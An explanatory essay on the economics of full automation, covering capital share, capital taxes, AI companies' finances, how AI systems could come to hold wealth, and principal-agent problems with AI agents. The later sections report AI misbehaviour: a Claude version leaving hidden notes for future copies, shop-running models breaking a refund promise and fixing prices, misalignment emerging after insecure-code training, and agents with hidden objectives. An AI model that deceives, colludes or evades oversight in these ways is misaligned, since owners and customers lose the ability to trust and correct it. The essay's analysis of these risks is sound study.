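Trammell seemed less worried about this in the later interview. He said private companies still account for well under a fifth of the total value of American firms, excluding the smallest, and that the leading AI developers would probably go public soon. Anthropic has since filed to do so, though OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

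Inheritance would matter more too. Today, heirs often squander family fortunes, and people who inherit nothing can earn a wage. In a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could rarely earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich people to use more trusts that stop their descendants from spending the money quickly. Most wealth would eventually belong to people who started out rich, saved the most and took enough investment risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bust.

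The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but that won't help once the equipment doesn't need workers.

### Whether capital can grow without limit

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but thinks it might stop at 70% or 80%. He argues that labour's share can fall to zero only if machines replace people perfectly at everything or capital grows without limit. Capital grows only while an extra machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware comes out, and savers want a 3% return, every new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are.

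In the example with σ at 2, suppose a unit of capital costs one unit of output, so it initially earns 40% a year before any loss of value. As capital accumulates, this return falls towards 16% but never below it. If the hurdle is 33%, people stop adding capital once they have about twice as much as they started with, and the capital share settles at about 48%. If the hurdle is 8%, they never stop, and the capital share approaches 100%.

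But Albrecht's 33% leaves out the benefit of obsolescence. Hardware becomes obsolete because the same money buys better hardware the next year. Suppose a $100 machine earns $30 this year, which isn't enough, and the cost of machine work then falls by 30%. Next year $100 buys 43% more machine work. If each unit of work is still worth as much, the new machine earns $43, which is enough. If the value of machine work falls as fast as its cost, the new machine earns $30 again. So whether capital can keep growing depends on how quickly people run out of valuable uses for more computing, which is the question Trammell raised about Moore's law.

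The day after Albrecht's reply, Trammell and Patel added a note that people might still work under full automation, and even earn very high wages. Those wages could become a negligible share of income only if income from capital grew faster than they did, so the note clarifies their claim but doesn't resolve Albrecht's doubt about unlimited growth.

### What a tax on capital would do

Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital. Countries would have to coordinate it, because investors can build their next factory somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she earns 5% a year and reinvests all her earnings in the other country, her capital there doubles in around a decade. If she earns 100% a year, it doubles within a year.

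They think large inheritances are especially good to tax, because people seem to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves. A tax on inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than a tax on money people plan to spend. Land can't move abroad, but they estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so a tax on those resources could raise at most that much.

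Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax, and the government takes half of all income from capital. Equipment then has to earn 10% before tax, so investors stop replacing it until it is scarce enough to earn that much. In Trammell's earlier example, where a worker's output rises with the square root of her equipment, this cuts her equipment from 100 units to 25 and her wage from 5 to 2.5. The tax raises 1.25 per worker, so even if the government gives her all of it, she has 3.75, less than before. An international agreement wouldn't solve this, because people can also avoid the tax by saving less.

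Albrecht's mechanism doesn't work in a fully automated economy, though he thinks the tax would fail there for the same reason. If output is proportional to capital, a machine earns the same before tax however few there are, so investors can't raise its return by letting other machines wear out. A 50% tax would cut owners' return from 20% to 10%, and there would be no wages to fall. Owners might save less, which would slow growth, a drawback that Trammell and Patel accept. The timing of the tax matters a great deal, because it could hurt workers if it came while most people still depended on wages.

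Some economists would rather tax consumption. In a note added on 3 January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that in an economy where output is proportional to capital, a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared out equally, wouldn't discourage saving. It would reduce inequality in what people can spend, but the ownership of capital would still become completely concentrated. They still want heavier taxes on larger fortunes, to stop a few owners from gaining too much power.

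The government could also use a broad tax to buy shares and give them to everyone, as Trammell suggested in the interview. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who also took part, worries that people who live on government cheques depend on whoever is in power. Shareholders would have property of their own. But he pointed out that someone would have to choose which shares to hand out, and might choose the wrong ones.

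### Whether inequality among owners matters

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that inequality would grow without limit if all of Trammell and Patel's assumptions held. In *Dos Capital*, he lists several unstated ones, including that people keep owning the capital and can still make sensible decisions about it, and that governments respect property claims of any size. He finds these implausible and expects AI systems to end up with the capital if they can own it.

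Even if the assumptions hold, he doesn't think inequality would be a problem in itself. He would happily let other people own galaxies if he and his family could live long and comfortable lives. He also thinks the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could provide for everyone.

The share of output that must be taxed to support everyone depends on how much the economy grows. If output per person rises from $80,000 to $1.6 million, a tax of 5% of output can pay everyone $80,000 a year. If output only doubles, the same payment would take half of output. Zvi warns against introducing a wealth tax now. He thinks California's proposed tax on billionaires would drive away the technology industry.

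According to Zvi, Patel objects to such extreme inequality even if everyone else has a real income of $10 million a year. Zvi grants that there is a practical reason to share that concern, because very rich people can turn wealth into political power and could use it to stop the payments that everyone else lives on.

### Who earns the income from compute now

In 2026, much of the profit from AI goes to the owners of Nvidia, which designs the chips. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% of the revenue came from data centres, and Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders.

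Some of Nvidia's suppliers may be sharing in the gains. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

Selling access to AI models has been much less profitable so far. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent 55% of this on compute and infrastructure, down from 201%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. After other costs, it made an operating loss of $693 million for the half, despite an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter. In the third quarter, its revenue was $16.8 billion and its adjusted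 operating margin was 11%, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Operating profit leaves out some items that net income includes, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with Nvidia's, but the difference is very large.

Anthropic's investors have gained from the company's rising value, despite its losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, mostly because the company had issued loans that investors could swap for shares, and those loans became more valuable as the company did. The investors who held the loans gained from that increase, which Anthropic recorded as a loss. Reports put Anthropic's likely value at listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, which makes sense only if buyers expect much larger profits later.

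Capital owners can also gain by owning several parts of the AI business. Hindustan Times notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. They could therefore gain whether the profits go to sellers of computing power or to model developers.

Cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips now because they hope to earn the money back later, so Nvidia's profits don't prove that AI already produces this much income. If the cloud companies don't earn it back, Nvidia's shareholders will have gained largely at the expense of those companies' shareholders and lenders. Anthropic has likewise agreed to buy up to $807 billion of computing power, chips and data centres over the next decade before it knows how much its customers will use, though some of the agreements are conditional.

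### Which assets would gain from full automation

The current winners may not keep their position. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the profit from past technologies went to the owners of things those technologies made more useful, rather than to the developers. Most of the gains from railways, for example, went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to transport. If rivals learn to make equally good AI chips, Nvidia's margin will shrink. Owners of power stations can earn a lot while electricity is scarce, but less once others have built enough new stations.

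The future value of land is harder to judge. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a home's value comes from the building and its location near other people. Trammell and Patel think both will matter less in an automated economy, although land could become very valuable if people eventually cover much of it with solar panels and robot factories.

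Investors can avoid guessing which of these assets will do best by buying a fund that holds shares in every listed company. Patel notes that most of the value created over the past century came from a small fraction of the economy that existed at its start, so a fortune with no stake in that fraction would have stagnated. Because developing countries own so little of the companies that supply AI, Trammell recommends that they start investing in them now, perhaps through a state fund. He also recommends that they keep spending on education in case AI develops slowly.

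### Whether competition passes the gain to customers

Imas compares two ways the gains from AI could be split between companies and users. Nearly everyone needs electricity, but most of the benefit goes to the people who use it, not the companies that sell it. With social media, which is also everywhere, the platforms took much of the profit. He thinks AI will be more like electricity if open models, which anyone can download and run, stay only six to nine months behind the best ones.

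At the claims firm, the software that replaced the clerks costs $2 million a year. If ten suppliers offer equally good software, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running it. Claims firms compete too, so insurance will become cheaper, including for people who own no AI shares. The suppliers' shareholders will gain less than they hoped.

However, competition only removes profits above the ordinary return on capital. When machines do all the work, that ordinary return makes up all income. In the example where 100 machines produce the value of 30 new ones each year, the machines' owners would still receive all of that value under perfect competition.

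Cheap goods would help anyone with some money. Trammell argues that even small savings could buy a lot, either because they would earn very high returns or because the prices of machine-made goods would be falling fast. But according to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Without wages, they could benefit from low prices only if someone gave them an income.

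## How AI systems could come to hold a growing share of wealth

As long as people own every machine, people as a group receive everything the machines earn. But AI systems might come to hold a small part of the world's wealth and invest it for their own objectives. If the law allowed it, an AI agent might keep part of what it earns, for example, or a founder might leave her fortune to a program. If that wealth grew faster than human wealth, AI systems could end up with most of the total without taking anything from anyone.

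### How a small advantage compounds

Let d be the difference between the yearly growth rates of AI wealth and human wealth. After t years,

AI wealth / human wealth = starting ratio × e^(d × t)

Suppose AI systems start with 0.1% of all wealth, so the ratio of AI to human wealth is 1 to 999. AI wealth grows by 13% a year and human wealth by 5%, both compounded continuously, so the difference in growth rates, d, is 0.08. AI systems hold half of all wealth after ln(999)/0.08, or about 86 years. By then, human wealth has grown about 75-fold. After another 27 years, the AI share is 90%.

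This table gives the number of years until AI systems hold half of all wealth:

| AI share at the start | 2-point advantage | 8-point advantage | 20-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 57 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 345 | 86 | 35 |
| 0.0001% | 691 | 173 | 69 |

If the world's wealth totalled $500 trillion, the bottom row would describe a single $500 million fund. It starts with a thousandth of the holdings in the row above but takes only twice as long to reach the same share of world wealth. How AI systems get their first money therefore matters less than whether they can keep an advantage for decades.

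Wealth grows by what it earns minus what its holder spends. An AI system could increase its share of wealth by earning more than other investors, but an advantage from clever trading gets harder to keep as the trader's wealth grows. If AI systems held 1% of all wealth and earned an extra 8% a year by buying assets from people who price them too low, everyone else would lose about 0.08% of their wealth a year, which they may not notice. If AI systems held half of all wealth, the same extra 8% would cost everyone else 8% a year, and people could avoid most of that loss by trading less. An AI system that earned more by building better factories wouldn't have this problem, because its gains wouldn't have to come from other investors.

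An AI system could also gain a larger share of wealth just by spending less, like the family in the earlier example that reinvested more of its earnings. A program that feels nothing gets no enjoyment from spending, so it has no reason to spend more than its objective requires. It does have to pay for chips and electricity, and those costs could wipe out a small fund. A program with $10,000 and a computing bill of $1,000 a year needs a 10% return to keep its balance from shrinking.

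### Patience and accurate beliefs

Economists have studied which investors end up with the wealth, mostly with human investors in mind. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes an old argument that markets favour traders with accurate information, and that prices come to reflect these traders' views as they get richer.

Suppose, for example, that a fair coin is tossed in each period, and investors divide their wealth between an asset that pays out on heads and one that pays out on tails. Ann puts half her wealth on each. Ben believes heads is more likely, so he puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails. Both pay the same prices, so changes in their relative wealth depend only on these proportions. Heads multiplies the ratio of Ben's wealth to Ann's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

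Ben tends to fall behind Ann because these results multiply over time, even though the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. After one head and one tail, his wealth relative to hers is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a loss of 4%, or about 2% a period. After 100 periods with 50 heads, his relative wealth is 13% of what it was at the start. He needs at least 56 heads to be ahead of Ann at that point, which happens about one time in seven.

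For any number of possible outcomes, the average loss per period from betting on the wrong odds is

I = Σ q × ln(q/α)

where q is an outcome's true probability, α is the fraction of wealth the investor puts on it, and Σ adds up the result for every outcome. For Ben, this is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. The loss is zero only for someone who bets in proportion to the true probabilities, as Ann does. Investors call this the Kelly rule, and it gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that if a single investor follows it and everyone else sticks to other fixed proportions, that investor's share of all wealth approaches 100%.

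Patience matters as well as accuracy. Blume and Easley give each investor a survival index,

survival index = ln(β) − I

where β measures how much the investor cares about the next period compared with this one. In their simplest example, β is also the fraction of wealth she saves. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses her whole share. Suppose a program joins Ann and Ben:

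| Investor | Saves each period | Puts on heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 94% | 50% | −0.062 |
| Ben | 97% | 60% | −0.051 |
| The program | 99% | 50% | −0.010 |

If only Ann and Ben are in the market, Ben ends up with most of the wealth despite his mistake, because he saves more. Prices then settle at his beliefs, and the asset that pays out on heads stays overpriced permanently. If the program is also in the market, both lose out to it. The program gains about 5% a period on Ann only because it spends less, since her beliefs are just as accurate. An AI system might therefore not need to be cleverer than people to end up with most of the wealth.

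According to Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), only patience and beliefs matter for investors' survival if markets are complete, meaning that investors can buy an asset that pays out in any situation they care about. QuantEcon's lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* credits Sandroni with establishing the same result in 2000.

### Learning the odds

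Neither people nor AI systems start out knowing the true odds. Easley and colleagues compare ways of learning them and find that an investor can learn well and still lose nearly all their wealth relative to someone who knew the odds from the start. Suppose Ann starts with no idea how biased the coin is and learns from the results. Her mistakes shrink towards zero, but her relative wealth keeps falling, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses. By the 10,000th toss, it is about a tenth of what it was at the 100th.

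Ben's loss would be that large much sooner, after about 113 tosses. If each toss stands for a year of investing, a small and shrinking disadvantage might not matter to people for centuries. It could matter sooner in markets where programs place thousands of bets a day.

A more sophisticated learner can also do worse than a simpler one. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models of the world and shifts her confidence towards those that fit the data. If the list is short and includes the true model, she learns so quickly that she keeps her share of wealth even against someone who knew the truth from the start. But if every model on the list is slightly wrong, she eventually loses everything to a slower learner who assumes less. The same happens if the list includes the true model but she makes small random errors each time she updates her confidence. An AI system with a detailed,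 confident and slightly mistaken model of the economy could therefore lose to people with a cruder method. And any investor who keeps betting nothing on a possible outcome will lose all her money when it happens.

### When the less accurate investor wins

Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy insurance against every way their career might go wrong. Blume and Easley found that the theory can fail in such markets, and that a much too optimistic investor can save so much that she comes to dominate the market. Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, studied an economy where one group knows how incomes behave and another is still learning. The learners lose wealth when markets are complete. If people can trade only a safe bond, the learners gain wealth and the better-informed group borrows up to its limit, but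 both groups survive.

The result also depends on investors' preferences. The standard model ties investors' dislike of risk to their willingness to put off spending. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) separates the two and finds that investors with less accurate beliefs can then dominate or survive alongside others under a broad range of plausible assumptions. According to QuantEcon, this is because optimists hold more risky assets, which pay more on average, and because expecting high returns can lead them to save more.

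In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley assume that total resources stay below some fixed limit, which may be their least realistic assumption for an economy full of AI. They note that their conclusions still hold if resources grow slowly, but may fail if they grow too quickly. An economy that grew 1,000-fold within a lifetime would fit their model poorly.

Wages could also protect people. In a complete market, Ben could sell all his future wages, bet the money and lose it. In practice he can't sell them, so he has new money to save next year however badly he invests. *Long-run heterogeneity in an exchange economy* lists untradable labour income among the conditions under which researchers have found that market selection can fail. AI that took people's jobs would remove this protection, unless people received another regular income they couldn't sell.

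So the theory gives a reason to expect patient and well-informed AI systems to gain wealth relative to people, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. An investor whose share shrinks to nothing has nothing left to spend if the economy's resources are fixed, but in a growing economy her share can fall without her becoming poorer.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Some writers on AI see a historical precedent in the landed aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, which was mainly farmland, and controlled the government. They lost their dominance within one or two centuries almost everywhere that industrialised, in many places without violence. This happened even though industry needed huge investments in factories, canals and railways, which should have greatly benefited people who already had capital.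 People could lose their dominance in the same way if they become a class of owners living off the work of machines.

According to this argument, the aristocrats' share of wealth fell partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories. A good field produced somewhat more than a poor one, but no field could grow a hundredfold. A factory owner could start with a small loan, reinvest the profits and within decades be richer than the local lord. The most valuable assets of an AI economy may likewise be things that hardly anyone owns today.

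Much of the growth came from businesses that did not exist yet or did not need outside money, so aristocrats would have struggled to buy a share of every new business, even by selling some land. Today, a fund that holds every listed company similarly leaves out private start-ups. An AI-run business that could pay for its own growth might never sell shares to people.

Landowners also found it hard to charge newcomers the full value of their land. A landlord knew roughly what a farm could produce, so he could set a rent that left the tenant with little more than a living, but he didn't know what a factory could earn on the same land. Suppose a riverside site is worth $100,000 a year to a mill owner and $10,000 to a farmer. The landlord, who knows only what a farmer would pay, asks for $20,000, and the mill owner keeps the other $80,000 and invests it. People who rent land, chips or money to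 AI systems could also charge too little, because the AI systems could better estimate what those resources would earn them.

The history is less clear than the argument suggests. Many aristocrats lost their land to revolutions, conquest and land reform rather than to better investors. Others invested in industry and became rich industrialists. Looking only at the noble families that are still wealthy would also be misleading, because families that lost everything are easier to overlook. We would need to know how many families fell into each group to tell how much wealth the aristocracy lost to competition alone.

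The comparison also assumes that AI systems would own factories and keep the profits, as industrialists did. An AI system that runs a factory for human shareholders is more like the factory's manager, and its success makes the shareholders richer, though managers may still have a lot of power over owners. Even if the comparison holds, many descendants of aristocrats have better medicine, food and heating than their ancestors did, though they have far less power.

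### How much has to leak

People who make this argument often add that owners can keep their share of a growing economy only if they capture all of the new value. If even 1% goes to newcomers, they will reinvest it, and the original owners' share will shrink forever. This is true, but how fast it shrinks depends heavily on how much goes to newcomers.

Suppose a fixed fraction L of the returns on the original owners' wealth goes to newcomers, who keep all the returns on their own wealth. The original owners' wealth then grows at 1 − L times the rate of the whole economy. When total wealth has grown G-fold, theirs has grown G^(1−L)-fold, and their share is

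share = G^(−L)

After 1,000-fold growth, which takes about 138 years at 5% a year or 35 years at 20%, the results are:

| Returns that leak to newcomers | Share the original owners keep | Growth in their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933-fold |
| 10% | 50% | 501-fold |
| 50% | 3% | 32-fold |

Total wealth would have to grow about 10^30-fold before a 1% leak cut the original owners' share to half, but only four-fold with a 50% leak. Proponents of the argument guess that existing owners capture less than half of new value today. The conclusion that owners would lose almost their entire share depends on this guess being right and staying right.

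Today's leaks also go mostly to other people, such as founders, employees with shares and customers who pay lower prices. This changes which people are rich but doesn't reduce the human share of wealth. Suppose half of all returns leak to newcomers, but only a tenth of that leak reaches AI systems that keep it. The leak from people to AI systems is then 5% of returns, and people still hold 71% of wealth after 1,000-fold growth.

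Wealth can also flow back from AI systems to people. If people lose 10% of their returns to AI systems, but a tax returns 5% of the AI systems' earnings to people, the human share stops falling when it reaches a third. In general, the human share settles at the fraction returned to people divided by the sum of the two fractions. Even a small return flow, if it continues, therefore keeps the human share from shrinking to nothing.

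### Hiring the same software

If AI systems are better investors than people, people can have the AI systems invest for them. The theory of market selection leaves this out because it assumes that owners invest according to their own beliefs. Ben, for example, can let the program choose his bets on coins, so he no longer loses money because his own beliefs are wrong. His wealth will still fall behind the program's by about 2% a period, because he chooses to save 97% of his wealth while the program saves 99%.

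Aristocratic landowners with 90% of the capital would probably have kept most of their wealth if 90% of the best engineers and managers had also worked faithfully for them. People could be in that position if the AI systems they hire really pursue their interests.

Superior skill moves wealth to AI systems only if they charge for it and keep the fee, or if they are entitled to the profits of the businesses they run. Suppose AI systems invest all of people's wealth at a return of 13% a year and charge an annual fee of 1% of that wealth. For simplicity, assume people spend nothing. If the fee goes to a company with human shareholders, people as a group lose nothing. If AI systems keep the fee and reinvest it at 13%, the human share of wealth falls by 1% of its current level each year, and AI systems hold half of all wealth after 69 years.

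That is sooner than the 86 years in the opening example, where AI systems had an 8-point advantage, because the fee applies to all human wealth from the first year. The advantage in the opening example applied at first only to the 0.1% of wealth that AI systems held.

People would do much worse if they lent their money at a fixed rate. If AI-run businesses earn 13%, pay human lenders 5% and keep the rest, AI systems hold half of all wealth in under nine years. But a business that earns 13% on borrowed money can offer lenders 6%, and a rival can then offer 7%. If many AI systems compete for human capital, interest rates should rise towards 13% and fees should fall towards the cost of the software. People could lose a great deal if the AI systems didn't compete, or if one had an ability that the others couldn't copy.

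The best software may also not be for sale. A company that developed much better investing software could make more money by using it than by renting it out. If people owned the company, this would concentrate wealth among them without reducing humanity's share of wealth.

### AI systems that run shops

An AI system would have to make a profit before it could build up wealth of its own. In early 2025, Anthropic let a version of its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave employees a 25% discount, though nearly all its customers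 were employees. When one pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more shops, in which weekly losses became rare. Requiring the model to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was one of the most useful changes. Adding an AI chief executive helped much less. It approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Both AI systems were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that such contracts had been illegal in the United States since 1958.

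The improvement took only months, but people did much of the shop's work: they delivered goods, filled shelves and got the AI systems out of trouble with customers. The AI shopkeeper could not make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. A business that had to pay wages for all this help might not make a profit. Customers also tried to trick the AI systems for fun, a problem most shops don't have. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar kiosk, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran through its $1,000 starting balance, according to Futurism.

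Andon Labs, which ran these shops with Anthropic, also has a simulation without human helpers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five attempts. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This figure may come from a version with competing machines, so it may not be comparable.

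Some of the money came from behaviour that could cost a real business more than it gained, through lost customers or prosecution for price-fixing. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay it because every dollar mattered. In a version with several competing machines, it agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The models may also be better at following the rules of a simulation than at running a business where the rules aren't written down.

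Even a consistently profitable AI-run shop wouldn't show that AI systems can accumulate wealth, because people own the shop and can take the money. Anthropic says that an AI that could improve itself and earn money without human help would be a striking new actor in economic and political life, but none of the AIs that ran these shops was close to doing that.

Trading needs no shelves or deliveries, so it might be an easier way for an AI system to make money by itself. But a trading contest that lasts a few weeks is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an AI trader's annual return is on average 8 percentage points higher than human investors', but luck shifts the gap by about 20 points in a typical year. It would take around 25 years of results to distinguish the advantage from luck with reasonable confidence. By then, the AI trader would have about seven times as much wealth as human investors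 who started with the same amount.

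## Owners who cannot fully observe their machines

The owners of an AI-run shop can keep the software from getting rich, however well it trades, by taking the profits. To do that, they need to know what the profits are and be able to stop the software from using them for something else. Owners of large companies have long had trouble with both.

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, made the problem famous in 1932 with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They argued that ownership had separated from control in America's largest companies. So many people held shares that nobody held enough to direct the managers, who largely ran the companies as they saw fit. Shareholders could vote, but most had little reason to find out what they were voting on. A shareholder who owns one share in 100,000 and spends $1,000 uncovering $10 million of waste gets back $100.

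### What a manager can keep

In economics, a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. An AI agent can be an agent in this sense. Agency rent is income that an agent keeps because the principal can't fully observe or replace the agent.

Suppose the owner of the claims firm opens a branch in another city and hires a manager to run it. The branch takes in $1.2 million a year. It costs $600,000 to run in a year of simple claims and $800,000 in a year of difficult ones, and both kinds of year are equally common. Only the manager knows which kind of year it is. If the owner will pay $800,000 whenever the manager reports a difficult year, the manager will report one every year. In simple years he then has $200,000 left over to spend on a bigger office or jobs for his friends, or to keep for himself.

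| What the owner does | Her average yearly income | Manager's average rent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the true costs for free | $500,000 | none |
| Always pays $800,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Never pays more than $600,000, so the branch closes in difficult years | $300,000 | none |
| Pays an auditor $60,000 a year to find out the costs | $440,000 | none |

The audit is worth paying for at $60,000. If it cost $150,000, the owner would do better to let the manager keep the extra money he makes from knowing the costs when she doesn't. Replacing him wouldn't help, because the next manager would have the same advantage.

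### When the agent is software

Software has no use for perks such as a bigger office, and owners might not need to monitor its effort either. Hadfield and Koh's survey *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that most people dislike work, whereas developers might be able to design AI agents that don't shirk. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) says it is still debated whether AI agents shirk, and suggests that an agent might, for example, save computing power to cut costs.

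A company that sells an AI service can earn an agency rent, which is profit it makes because the customer can't observe what it does. Suppose a customer will gain $10 if the service completes a task. The seller can use a cheap model, which costs 10 cents and succeeds 60% of the time, or a strong one, which costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. The customer can't see which model the seller used, so for a flat fee the seller will use the cheap one. If the customer instead pays a share of the $10 whenever the task succeeds, the strong model becomes more profitable for the seller once that share exceeds 30%. At about 30%, the seller earns $2.70 on average, spends $1 and keeps $1.70 as agency rent, while the customer gets $6.30. A customer who could see the model would pay $1 for the strong one and get $8 on average.

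*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind and the best contract for the customer. Its tests used six pairs of models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. When both sides used simple learning algorithms, they settled on contracts and choices close to the predicted ones.

This rent goes to the AI company's shareholders, so people still receive it. People as a group would lose if the software itself diverted resources to a purpose nobody had chosen.

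To explain how that could happen, Hadfield and Koh compare training AI to writing a contract. A contract can't cover every situation, so a manager can follow its terms and still disappoint the owner. Similarly, developers can't specify everything they want from AI agents, and training may give the agents somewhat different objectives, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing."

An owner has some means of controlling software that she lacks with human managers. She can test it on a thousand invented claims before trusting it with a real one. She can also erase its memory and repeat a test, a method that Hadfield and Koh say researchers have studied for screening AI systems for misaligned goals. If the software behaves badly, someone can retrain it.

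Each of these advantages has a drawback. During safety testing, a version of Claude that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Retraining can have side effects. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, it also suggested that a user hire an assassin to deal with marital trouble. And the owner of the claims firm probably can't retrain the software herself, because she rents it from a developer that keeps its methods secret. Hadfield and Koh call such systems "doubly-inscrutable", since even their developers don't understand them well.

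Copying also makes it harder to judge performance by comparison. If the owner has ten branches, each with a human manager, and one manager spends 20% more than the others, she will ask why. If all ten branches run the same software and it overspends by 20% everywhere, no branch looks unusual. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may make the same mistakes at the same time, both within a firm and across firms.

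*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that better tools for looking inside AI systems may not remove the problem of hidden information, because seeing a system's internal states wouldn't reliably reveal its intent. It recommends limiting what agents can do and rewarding them for serving the principal's objective. Limits seem easier to impose on software than on managers. An owner can set a payment limit that the software can't exceed, although a tight limit also blocks useful payments.

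Competition may push owners to give up the final decision as well. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of a chain of decision-makers, each of whom may correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. The firm makes the fewest errors when the last decision-maker is the one with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors. If a human reviewer corrects 50% of the errors she sees and spoils 5% of the correct decisions (a ratio of 10), while software corrects 60% and spoils 2% (a ratio of 30), the software should check the human's decisions. At present the last decision-maker is likely to be a person, but Hadfield and Koh do not consider this inevitable.

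In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Korinek (2026) divides this shift into four stages. AI is first a calculator, then an adviser whose recommendations people approve, then an agent that decides how to meet objectives people set, and finally an actor that interprets or sets objectives itself. He thinks we are moving rapidly from the second stage to the third, and that economists have barely begun to study the third and fourth.

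### An economy of machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an extreme case of this loss, in which people may end up with nothing to consume. This can happen even though people own all the firms and electricity, decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug any machine, while the machines own nothing.

Each firm has one machine, which wears out after one period. The machine turns electricity into output. Its software first uses that output to make a set number of copies of the machine, and the rest becomes consumer goods. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. The supply of electricity is fixed.

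To put numbers on this, suppose H machines with E units of electricity produce 4HE/(H + E) units of output, and there are 100 units of electricity. People get the most consumer goods with 100 machines:

| | Best outcome for people | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 300 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Output per machine | 2 | 1 |
| Output used for copies | 100 | 300 |
| Goods for people | 100 | 0 |

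Total output is 50% higher in the worst outcome than in the best one, but all of it goes to replacing machines, so nobody enjoys it. People can still turn off the power, but they gain nothing by doing so. Electricity and machines both have a price of zero because nothing turns electricity into goods that people want. In principal-agent terms, the agents' rent has grown to 100% of output.

Suppose an error in copying creates a variant that makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 consumer goods. Whether it spreads depends on the price of its copies. In the best outcome, a machine, a consumer good and a unit of electricity each cost 1. A firm with an ordinary machine pays 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity, sells one copy and one consumer good, and breaks even. If the variant's copies also sell for 1, a firm with a variant earns 1.1 + 0.9 = 2 and breaks even too. The firm has no reason to unplug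 it, so the number of variants grows by 10% per generation.

If buyers can recognise the variant and will pay nothing for it, the firm earns only 0.9 from consumer goods and spends 1 on electricity. It does better to leave the machine unplugged, so the variant dies out. In this example, any price below 1 would be enough. Ely and Szentes show that when people can perfectly tell machines apart, such prices exist and keep the best outcome stable, but some other prices that markets could settle on do not. If all machines sold for the same price, variants would spread even though everyone could recognise them.

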